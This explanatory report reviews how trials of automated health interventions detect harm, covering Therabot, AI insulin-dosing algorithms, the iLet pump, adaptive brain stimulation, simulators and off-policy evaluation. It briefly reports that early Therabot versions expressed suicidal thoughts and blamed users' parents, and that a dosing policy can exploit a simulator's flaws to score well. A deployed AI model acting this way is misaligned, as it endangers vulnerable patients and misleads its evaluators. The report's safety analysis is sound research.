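| PEARL | Message ratings, exit survey, change in effect over two months | 1,522 of 13,463 withdrew | No count |
| DIAMANTE | No measure | 13 of 195 never installed the app or deleted it at once | Depression scores at the start only |
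| StayWell | Share of mood questions answered | 54 texted "STOP" | Average depression and anxiety scores, and alerts for dangerous words |
| PowerED | 46 of 228 asked for fewer calls | Weekly response fell from 89.5% to 65.9% | Self-reported opioid risk, with no data on overdoses |

### Therapy chatbots

In PEARL and StayWell, the designers could read every message before the trial began. A generative AI chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so no ethics committee can read all its possible replies in advance.

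Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of such a therapy chatbot, Therabot. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), one early version expressed suicidal thoughts and another kept blaming users' problems on their parents. The team retrained it on material based on established psychotherapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that more than 90% of an earlier version's replies then followed good practice, which persuaded the team to go ahead.

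*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The chatbot, Therabot, was given to 106 of them, and the other 104 went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell on average by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%.

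When Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Clinicians also supervised its replies. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that clinicians contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had already told them. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) gives medical advice as an example of what they corrected.

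The 15 safety contacts don't show that Therabot made anyone suicidal. People with depression often have suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot may have brought them to light sooner. Comparison with the waiting list can't settle the question, because people on the list had no conversations for clinicians to read. The good results also don't show that Therabot would be safe without supervision, since staff monitored the chatbot for everyone who used it. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* repeated the team's warning that such systems can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

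Later studies have reported little harm, but their groups were mostly small or at low risk. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a pilot that excluded higher-risk users, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert and none needed a phone call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), another pilot, recorded no serious adverse events and no alerts while therapists could monitor the exchanges. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), a randomised trial, participants could use the chatbot only during scheduled sessions, which is unlike ordinary use. Therabot's users, for example, wrote more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night.

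Participants are rarely supervised as closely as Therabot's were. Most studies in the 2026 review of safety mechanisms reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. Some dangers also don't depend on the wording of any single reply. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes people using a chatbot as a crisis service instead of contacting a professional, or believing it has clinical authority.

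### "None reported" and "none occurred"

PEARL followed its participants for up to 2,200 person-years. Over that much time, some of them must have fallen, become ill or gone to hospital, whatever messages they received. The paper reports no adverse events of any kind, so an injury caused by a message would have gone unreported too.

Trials of digital health interventions often report adverse events incompletely. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* examined 23 completed randomised trials. Sixteen mentioned adverse events in any publication, but only six reported them in the main results paper, and only four considered whether the events were related to the treatment. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety* found 18 trials in people with physical illnesses that addressed adverse events. Half of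 them reported none. In those that reported any, adverse events affected between 2% and 11% of participants.

Reporting is even worse for mood monitoring, which every StayWell participant did daily. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (2025) reviewed 77 studies in people with depression or bipolar disorder. Fifteen reported adverse events by counting participants who dropped out, two stated that there had been none, and the other 60 did neither. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (2026) lists anxiety about giving the wrong answer, guilt over missed entries and fatigue among the possible effects of tracking symptoms. All three StayWell groups rated their moods, so comparing the groups could not reveal harm from the monitoring itself.

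Trials record more adverse events when researchers look harder for them. *Effect of Medication Optimization vs Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Among US Veterans* compared two treatments for back pain, but staff asked systematically about adverse effects only in the medication arm. They recorded serious adverse events in eight people in that arm and two in the therapy arm, an imbalance the researchers had expected. The events included urinary infections and a knee replacement, which suggests that some of the difference arose because staff asked one group more systematically. Asking every participant picks up a lot of ordinary illness. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* (2026), a trial for students with social anxiety, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. Recording these minor illnesses is reassuring because it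 suggests that the team would probably have recorded more serious harm too.

The harms a trial records also depend on how it defines an adverse event. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the Therabot trial as having noted no adverse events, although clinicians had contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns. Many trials would count new or worsening suicidal thoughts as adverse events. *The Veteran Affairs' Whole Health Approach for Chronic Pain Management* did, and reported them in 13% to 16% of patients in every arm, including usual care. If a trial in a similar population reports none, the researchers most likely didn't ask about them.

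Some risk remains possible even when a trial counts harms carefully and finds none. If none of *n* participants has an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true risk is about 3/*n*. For the 106 people who used Therabot, that limit is nearly 3%, or one person in 35, so a trial of that size could easily miss a rare but serious harm.

### How dropout hides harm

People who get worse may be more likely to leave. Suppose that 10% of participants deteriorate, and that half of these complete the final questionnaire, compared with 80% of everyone else. If *p* is the share who deteriorate, and *a* and *b* are the chances that a deteriorated and a non-deteriorated participant respond, the trial will observe a deterioration rate of

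*p* *a* / [ *p* *a* + (1 − *p*) *b* ],

which here is 6.5%. More than a third of the apparent risk has vanished, although every answer was honest.

The uncertainty in real trials can be much larger. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reported adverse event data for 211 of the 523 people given the app and 307 of the 522 controls. Among those who responded, about 23% of app users and 24% of controls reported suicidal thoughts. If none of the 312 app users who did not respond had suicidal thoughts, the true figure for the app group was 9%, and if all of them did, it was 69%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data can't rule out a substantial difference between the groups in either direction.

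One remedy is to repeat the analysis with every missing participant counted as worse. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a small trial in which no one who completed it got worse in either group. Counting the missing as worse raised the figure to 11% in the treated group, or four people, and left it at zero among the controls. Those four are the people the researchers most need to contact, though the result doesn't prove that the treatment harmed them.

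When the algorithm keeps learning during the trial, dropout also distorts what it learns. A participant who leaves because of its messages provides no more data, so the algorithm gets at most a few bad results from that person and many good ones from those who stay. It may then send the same messages more often to people who enrol later.

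## What harm have trials of automated dosing and brain stimulation recorded?

Trials of automated insulin dosing have recorded few serious injuries, and investigators blamed several of those on pump equipment rather than on the algorithm's choices. These trials measured harm better than the message trials did, because most participants wore a glucose sensor and dangerously low glucose has a standard definition. But most were small and short, and in many a doctor or the participant could reject a dose. The evidence on adaptive brain stimulation is more limited, and the main trials used devices that follow a fixed rule.

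### Why insulin errors are dangerous

The rapid-acting insulin in pumps starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The pump can't take back a dose, so if blood sugar starts to fall too fast, the algorithm can only hold back further insulin while the earlier dose keeps working. Severely low blood sugar can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (Victoria-Montesinos, Llopis-Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains that exercise soon after a meal is especially risky because the muscles take up more sugar while insulin from the mealtime dose stops the liver from releasing enough to replace it.

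Too little insulin causes harm more slowly than too much. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and a pump provides no long-acting insulin as a reserve. If delivery stops, ketoacidosis can develop within a day or so, and sometimes within hours. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, so the absence of ketoacidosis in a five-day type 2 trial is weak evidence about the risk in type 1.

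The trials mostly report time in range, the share of the day that blood sugar spends between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). A low usually counts as severe if the person needed someone else's help, and some trials also count any reading below about 2.2 mmol/L as severe.

### Seven randomised trials

In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025. They found no increase in severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis or other serious adverse events, and no such event that they could attribute to the algorithms' doses. They rated the risk of bias as low in only one of the seven trials.

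The trials randomised 321 people. If everyone had finished, they would have used the tested systems for about 24 years combined. About 20 of those years come from ABC4D and PEPPER, two systems that suggest mealtime doses and adjust their advice based on the results of earlier meals. Participants chose whether to follow each suggestion, so the good safety record is partly due to their decisions. In the ABC4D trial they accepted 79% of the meal doses, compared with 94% from an ordinary dose calculator, and they more often took less insulin than the app advised.

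In three of the trials, the algorithm delivered the insulin itself. One tested a neural network on 15 adults in a hotel for 20 hours. In another, 25 adults spent 76 hours using a system that adjusted insulin during exercise based on smartwatch data. The third tested a system named AIDANET on six participants. The three trials total about 134 days of use across all participants, with no serious adverse events.

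In a much larger observational study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, users of Loop, an open-source automated insulin system, had 51 severe lows in six months, or 18.7 per 100 person-years. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 to Loop. At that rate, 134 days of use would have about a 7% chance of including even one severe low, so the three small trials would probably have recorded none whether or not their algorithms were safer than Loop.

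The AIDANET trial tested a high level of automation in only six adults with type 1 diabetes. They spent one week on their usual commercial system and one on AIDANET, which dosed insulin for five days without being told about meals. Average blood sugar was 9.0 mmol/L, compared with 9.3 in the usual-care week, and participants spent 1.6% of the time below 3.9. Staff monitored them remotely.

AIDANET's neural network was a compact copy of an existing dosing algorithm and did not learn its dosing from the participants. The team could therefore compare its doses with the original's before using it on a patient. In a check against past data, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original's.

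### A comparison with senior doctors

The trial that Rodrigues and colleagues rated at low risk of bias was also the largest. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. For five days, 75 received doses recommended by an algorithm, and 74 received doses set by endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience.

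Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the algorithm and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the algorithm to 8.0 better, so the trial met its goal of ruling out a result more than 6 points worse. Readings below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) or above 360 mg/dL (20 mmol/L) were slightly less common with the algorithm, but the differences were not statistically significant. Neither group had a reading below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L) or a case of ketoacidosis. One patient in the algorithm group had a bruise from a glucose sensor.

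Doctors reviewed the algorithm's doses on their morning rounds but changed only eight of 760, so the results mostly reflect its recommendations. One of those eight doses might still have hurt someone if left unchanged. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery, whose insulin needs can be harder to predict. It was large enough to compare average blood sugar but far too small to compare rates of severe low blood sugar.

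### RL-DITR, from records to patients

RL-DITR is one of the few insulin systems based on reinforcement learning that researchers have developed on hospital records and then tested in a clinical trial. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained and tested it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment.

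Wang and colleagues first built a patient model, which predicts how someone's blood sugar will respond to a dose. They then trained a second model, the policy, to choose doses by trial and error on patients simulated by the first. They also penalised the policy for straying from the doses that doctors had given. This kept its choices close to normal practice, where the records contained plenty of examples.

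The reward came from blood sugar readings and ranged from −1 to 1. Every reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) scored −1, so a reading of 3.8 mmol/L, which a glass of juice can correct, scored the same as one of 1.5 mmol/L, which can be fatal. The pull towards doctors' doses may have partly made up for this.

The first tests used past cases, so no patient received the algorithm's doses. Three specialists set reference doses for 40 patients, and the team measured how far the algorithm and 15 doctors were from them:

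| Who chose the dose | Average distance from the specialists' dose |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Doctors with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 units |

Average error is a poor guide to safety. An algorithm that is wrong by one unit every time has the same average error as one that is right 19 times and wrong by 20 units once, but only the second is likely to put someone in intensive care. Another test used cases from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Specialists who didn't know which plan was which preferred the algorithm's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.

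Next, the team connected RL-DITR to a hospital's computer system and asked endocrinologists to judge 40 of its plans for 20 current patients. The doctors initially found about 70% of the plans acceptable, and they used a plan for treatment only after approving it. If their judgement was sound, an algorithm acting alone at this stage would have given many patients wrong doses.

The final step was a 2022 trial with 16 patients, each taking part for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Between the first and last 24 hours, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, while the share of time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe low blood sugar or high blood sugar with ketosis.

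The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from hospital care. The patients ate standard meals at regular times, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged, which also removed several common causes of dangerously low blood sugar. The doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, and the trial can't show what would have happened if the patients had received those doses.

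### What zero events in 16 patients can rule out

Suppose each patient in such a trial has the same probability *p* of a severe low, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 16 has one is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

If the true risk were 17%, one trial of this size in 20 would still record no severe lows. The 3/*n* shortcut used above for Therabot gives 19% here because it is slightly too high for small groups.

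| Patients, none with a severe low | Upper 95% limit for the risk per patient |
|---|---|
| 6 (AIDANET) | 39% |
| 16 (RL-DITR) | 17% |
| 75 (algorithm group in Ying and colleagues' trial) | 4% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true risk with RL-DITR is probably far below 17%, given how closely its doses followed normal practice and how carefully doctors checked them, but the results from its 16 patients can't establish that on their own. Each limit applies only to the length and conditions of its own trial. The limit for RL-DITR covers up to five days in hospital with a doctor confirming the doses, and doesn't directly measure the risk over a year at home without that check.

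The calculation also assumes that injuries are independent. All 16 patients received doses from the same policy, so a fault that appears only in a rare situation, such as sudden kidney failure, could have been present without affecting any of them.

### Doses learned during the trial

*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) tested an algorithm that learned from its participants during the trial, whereas RL-DITR had finished learning before its trial began. Fatty meals usually require more insulin and meals before exercise less, but the right adjustment differs from person to person. Over 16 weeks, the algorithm learned these adjustments for 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their own insulin.

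The share of time spent below 3.9 mmol/L fell from 5.3% to 1.8% after fatty meals and from 5.3% to 1.4% after meals followed by exercise. The second result is encouraging because exercise after a meal is a common cause of lows. But all 15 participants used the algorithm, and people who pay close attention to their meals and exercise for four months may get better at managing them without it. Time spent low is also an imperfect substitute for a count of severe lows, since a few mild lows can last longer in total than one severe low.

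Several of the same researchers ran a larger trial with a comparison group. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) randomised 84 adults with type 1 diabetes to an app that updated their dose settings weekly or to the same app without the updates. The algorithm estimated which settings would have worked best in the previous week, then moved the current settings towards them, going further when the estimate was more certain. Staff had to approve a change only if it moved a setting more than 30% from its starting value or its last approved value.

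Over 12 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% in the group with the updates and from 8.6% to 8.5% in the group without them. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. Because only 42 people used the algorithm, these results are compatible with a risk of severe low blood sugar of up to about 7% over 12 weeks.

The group with weekly updates reported 22 adverse events and the other group reported four. Twelve of the 22 were COVID-19 or other upper respiratory infections, which insulin doses are very unlikely to cause, and the three serious ones were two broken bones and a stomach illness. Participants and staff knew who was using the algorithm, so people in that group may have been more likely to mention an illness. The difference in totals is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm's doses caused harm.

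### A pump that adapts and doses by itself

Unlike any of these systems, the iLet bionic pancreas both adapts to its user and delivers insulin without anyone approving the dose. It starts with only the person's body weight and continually adjusts to their needs, according to *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (Kumar, Aakash and colleagues, 2025). Neither the user nor the doctor can change its dosing. Users still enter when they are eating and whether the meal is larger or smaller than usual.

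diaTribe's *Bionic Pancreas Improves A1C and Time in Range* describes the main trial, in which 219 people with type 1 diabetes used the device for 13 weeks and 107 kept their usual treatment. Participants were between 6 and 79 years old. HbA1c fell by half a percentage point more with the device. There were 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 with usual treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.39). No one developed ketoacidosis.

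Those rates correspond to about ten severe lows in one group and three in the other. With so few events, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about 0.5 to 6, so we can't tell from this trial whether the device prevents or causes severe lows.

An extension of the trial shows how much one person can affect these numbers. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a collection of conference abstracts, reports that 90 people from the comparison group later used the bionic pancreas for 13 weeks. One adult had two severe lows on usual treatment and two more on the device. A child developed ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing and small needle or cannula that carry insulin into the body.

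Kumar and colleagues pooled several reports on the device and found that its users had 15 times the odds of an adverse event. That figure is unreliable because the reports seem to overlap. Two of them list 107 and 112 device users, which add up to the 219 in the main trial, and a third has the same total number of adults as the first. The figure also combines very different events. According to NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*, the most common adverse event with the device was high blood sugar caused by pump equipment problems, which could not affect people in the comparison group who injected insulin.

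### Harm from tubes, needles and interruptions

Other closed-loop trials recorded similar problems. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week trial, one of the 46 people in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis because an infusion set failed. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, one of 26 people went to hospital with an abscess where the pump's cannula entered the skin.

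*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested a closed-loop system on people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. One participant had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, but the system had not been running for at least 24 hours.

The risk of the whole treatment matters when deciding whether to enrol people, even though investigators had good reason to separate these events from the algorithm's decisions. Ketoacidosis makes a participant just as ill whether the cause is a blocked tube or a bad dosing decision. Small trials may also miss rare equipment faults like those that led to the Tandem pump recalls.

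Commercial closed-loop pumps have a much larger evidence base than the experimental systems. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a comparison of 28 randomised trials in type 1 diabetes, which found similar rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis across the systems. Most of these pumps still depend on users to announce meals. Their record supports automatic delivery within limits that engineers and clinicians have tested, but it is weaker evidence about an algorithm that can change its policy freely.

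### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses to areas of the brain involved in movement. Conventional devices stimulate at a constant setting. An adaptive device also records brain activity through the electrodes and adjusts the current in response. A common design increases stimulation when beta waves, a rhythm associated with slowness and stiffness, rise above a threshold.

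The main trial is ADAPT-PD, which Bronte-Stewart and colleagues reported in 2025. It had no randomised comparison with conventional stimulation, and it enrolled people who were already doing well on that treatment. Most of those who then used the adaptive mode had about as many hours of good movement as before, or more. Side effects of stimulation occurred while clinicians set up the adaptive mode, and the team reported no serious adverse events caused by the device. Because participants already had their implants, the trial provides little evidence about the risks of surgery, which include bleeding in the brain and infection.

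Oehrn and colleagues (2024) made a stricter comparison, but in only four patients. Each used adaptive and conventional stimulation at home in random order, without knowing which was active. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time patients spent with their most troublesome movement symptom. Four patients are far too few to establish safety. Even if none had a serious adverse event, the upper limit for the risk would be 53%.

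The devices in both trials followed fixed rules. Clinicians or researchers chose the brain signal, the thresholds and the upper and lower limits on current, and the device adjusted stimulation within those limits. Neither trial exposed anyone to an algorithm that explored different kinds of stimulation.

### Which systems learned, and who approved the doses?

| System | Learned during the trial? | Who approved the intervention? | People who used it, and for how long |
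|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | No | A doctor, twice a day | 16, up to 5 days |
| Ying and colleagues' system | No | A doctor, every morning | 75, 5 days |
| ABC4D and PEPPER | Yes, from earlier meals | The participant, at each meal | 87 randomised, 12 weeks |
| Jafar and colleagues' system | Yes | The participant, who injected the insulin | 15, 16 weeks |
| Kobayati and colleagues' system | Yes, weekly | Staff for large changes; the participant could override any dose | 42, 12 weeks |
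| AIDANET and the two other small automatic systems | No | No one | 46, from 20 hours to 7 days |
| iLet bionic pancreas | Yes, for each user | No one, though users announced meals | 219, then 90 more, 13 weeks |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | No | No one, within limits set by clinicians | 4 in the randomised trial; dozens in ADAPT-PD |

The seventh trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues tested a voice assistant that told people with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their daily insulin. It doesn't fit neatly into the table because the conversation was automated but the dosing followed fixed rules that clinicians had approved. Participants using the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care, and had no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The result supports frequent dose adjustment but doesn't show that a learning algorithm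 is safe.

The bionic pancreas provides the best evidence on a system that learned and acted alone, but that evidence covers about 77 person-years of use in the trial and its extension. Some commercial pumps also adjust a few settings to the user, so the distinction between them and the bionic pancreas is not sharp. All of these devices learn in a restricted way, moving one person's doses towards a blood sugar target without exploring. They also don't pool users' data during use the way Oralytics did.

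None of these trials let a reinforcement learning algorithm both learn from participants and deliver insulin to them without approval. Engineers have built such controllers. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that need no meal announcements, describes one that its developers tested on virtual patients.

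## What must be tested before the first participant is exposed?

Developers usually test a new policy for a strong intervention in stages before using it on people in their daily lives. They try it on simulated participants, check it against past records, run it silently beside normal care, and then let it choose interventions for a few closely supervised people. Nobody receives the policy's choices in the first three stages, so those stages cannot show how the choices affect people.

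| Stage | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | Gross errors, unstable dosing, and bad responses to faults that developers thought to simulate | Harms that the simulator leaves out |
| Past records | Poor results where clinicians often did what the policy recommends | Harm from choices that clinicians rarely made |
| Silent running beside normal care | Missing data, delays, wrong units and absurd recommendations | Harm from recommendations that look reasonable |
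| A small supervised group | Common harms, and failures that staff provoke on purpose | Rare harms, and harms that staff prevented |
| Wider, less supervised use | Less common harms, and problems of everyday life | Very rare harms, and harms that take years |

For toothbrushing prompts, a simulation and a small pilot may be enough. Insulin needs every stage.

### Simulated people with type 1 diabetes

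The best-known simulator in this field is UVA/Padova, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. It is a set of equations for how sugar and insulin move through the body, described in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). In the model, sugar from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, insulin enters the blood from under the skin, the liver releases more sugar, and the brain, muscles and other tissues use it up. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, the simulator has 13 differential equations, with 36 physiological parameters for each virtual person. Its makers drew parameter values at random to create 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

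A developer connects an algorithm to a virtual person through a simulated sensor and pump, then sets a schedule of meals. A day of automated dosing takes under two seconds to simulate, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*. Developers can also study events too dangerous to test on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a similar simulator at Cambridge that can reproduce lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the user forgot to announce.

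According to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's makers, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials on January 18, 2008. By the end of May that year, human trials in Virginia and Padua had been approved based on simulation alone.

In its 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, the FDA accepts computer models in place of "expensive and time-consuming animal experiments" as evidence for starting or expanding human trials, but it still expects developers to run those trials. Papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which overstates what the agency has agreed to. The FDA published broader guidance in 2023, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. According to a summary by RegDesk, a consultancy, it lets models supplement or replace some animal or clinical studies, because no set of studies can cover every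 clinical scenario.

The first version of the simulator had a gap that mattered for safety. It underestimated low blood sugar, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes. In 2013 the makers changed the equation for how fast the body's tissues take up sugar in response to insulin:

*U* = [*V*₀ + *V*₁ *X* (1 + *r* × *risk*)] × *G* / (*K* + *G*).

Here *G* is the amount of sugar in the tissues, *X* is the delayed action of insulin, and *V*₀, *V*₁, *K* and *r* are constants for each virtual person. The *risk* term is zero at the person's normal blood sugar and grows as blood sugar falls towards 60 mg/dL. It reflects experiments in which insulin acted more strongly once blood sugar was low. The 2008 version of the simulator lacked this term, so a dosing algorithm could look safer in the simulator than it would be in a patient. By the time of the revision,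 32 academic research groups had used the older version.

Both versions were also valid only for a narrow range of conditions. Dalla Man and colleagues warn that they and the FDA had validated and accepted the simulator only for a single meal, and that simulating several meals would give unrealistic results. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a virtual person responded identically to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. The simulator still did not include exercise in 2022, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* that simulated trials generally leave out missed doses,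 dosing errors and other medicines.

Many learning algorithms for insulin dosing have been tested only on simulated patients. In *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a mealtime dosing algorithm this way. Time in range rose from 74.1% to 80.9% in ten virtual adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% in ten virtual adolescents. Robohub's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives* (2023) reports on a study with 30 virtual patients and 7,000 days of data. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (January 2026) describes a controller tested on 20 virtual patients.

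Simulating more days reduces chance error but can't correct errors in the simulator's equations. If nobody in the simulator exercises, a million days without severe low blood sugar would be no evidence that the algorithm is safe during exercise. An algorithm trained in the same simulator that later tests it can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If virtual people recover too easily from low blood sugar, a policy that keeps their levels close to the lower limit will score well.

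### Simulated behaviour

An insulin simulator uses physiological equations, which give it some basis for predicting the effect of an untried dose. Researchers have no comparable equations for why a person ignores a message or gives up on an app, so they build simulated participants from the behaviour of earlier real participants.

In 2026, Gazi, Gao and colleagues described a method for this testing in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*. A JITAI-Twin simulates the group of people a trial will recruit, and the team updates it after each trial. To build it, the team draws a diagram of what is likely to affect what, fits statistical models to earlier data and fills the gaps with expert judgement. The team then creates variants of the simulation with different assumptions and looks for an algorithm that performs well in all of them.

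An earlier trial can differ greatly from the one its data are used to simulate. The first HeartSteps trial took place in Michigan, and the second in Seattle with people who had high blood pressure. Between the two, the activity tracker went off the market and the team added a measure of app use. For the third version, the designers want to reward the algorithm for improving how people feel about exercise. No earlier trial had measured those feelings, so the simulation uses estimates based on how much people moved.

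*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Oralytics team had even less to work with, because their earlier brushing data came from people who had received no prompts. Dental and behavioural experts on the team suggested a range of plausible effects of prompts, which the designers added to the simulated participants. They compared candidate algorithms by the average brushing score and by the score at the 25th percentile, to see how people with the worst brushing would fare.

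These simulations assume that prompts work roughly as the experts expect, so they can show whether an algorithm learns quickly and copes with noisy data, but not whether that assumption is correct. If prompts made some people brush less, the Oralytics simulation would reveal the danger only if somebody had thought to include that effect. Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that a true validation needs data from the coming trial, which will arrive too late to change the simulation. They also advise against excluding participants who lost interest, since a simulation built only from people who stayed would hide the effects of burden.

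For opioid counselling, experts would have to guess how often a missed call leads to a relapse, and an algorithm could pass every simulated test because that guess was too low.

### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different policy would have performed. One common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. If the new policy chooses an option with probability π and clinicians chose it with probability *b*, each matching decision gets the weight π / *b*. For a series of decisions, the weights multiply.

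Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar patients. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose of insulin and 980 a low dose, and a new policy recommends the high dose for everybody. Only the 20 high-dose records show the effects of the recommended dose, so the method counts each of them as 50 patients. If the high dose causes severe low blood sugar in 5% of people, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 had it, in which case the estimated risk would be zero.

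Doctors also had reasons for their choices. They may have given the high dose to people whose bodies respond weakly to insulin, and who could have tolerated a dose that would injure most of the other 980. More records would reduce the effect of chance but not this bias. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records include what the doctors based their decisions on.

Repeated decisions make the shortage of data much worse. If doctors chose the high dose 2% of the time on each of two days, and the two days' choices were independent, we would expect only 0.4 in 1,000 patients to have received it on both days.

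### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues used intensive-care records to train a policy that recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. In off-policy evaluation, the policy scored higher than the clinicians, and death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those it recommended.

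That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Patients who are recovering need little treatment, so doctors and a cautious policy will often agree about them, and they will usually survive whichever one chooses their treatment. Gottesman and colleagues warned in the same year that evaluations based on thousands of records can depend on a handful of patients when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients made medical sense.

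Festor and colleagues (2022), who included some of the original team, then defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the AI Clinician's recommendations fell into each. It made fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of them, with no significant difference for the fourth. The team then retrained it with penalties for such choices. Testing for specific hazards was a better safety test than relying on an overall score because a reader can see which dangers it covered, but it still used past records and couldn't show how patients would have responded.

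### GLUCOSE

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, developed GLUCOSE, an algorithm that recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on records from 5,228 patients and tested it on records from another 920 at the same hospital and 649 at other hospitals. The training method penalised doses that were rare in the records. It also estimated the whole range of possible outcomes for each dose, because an average can hide a small chance of dangerously low blood glucose.

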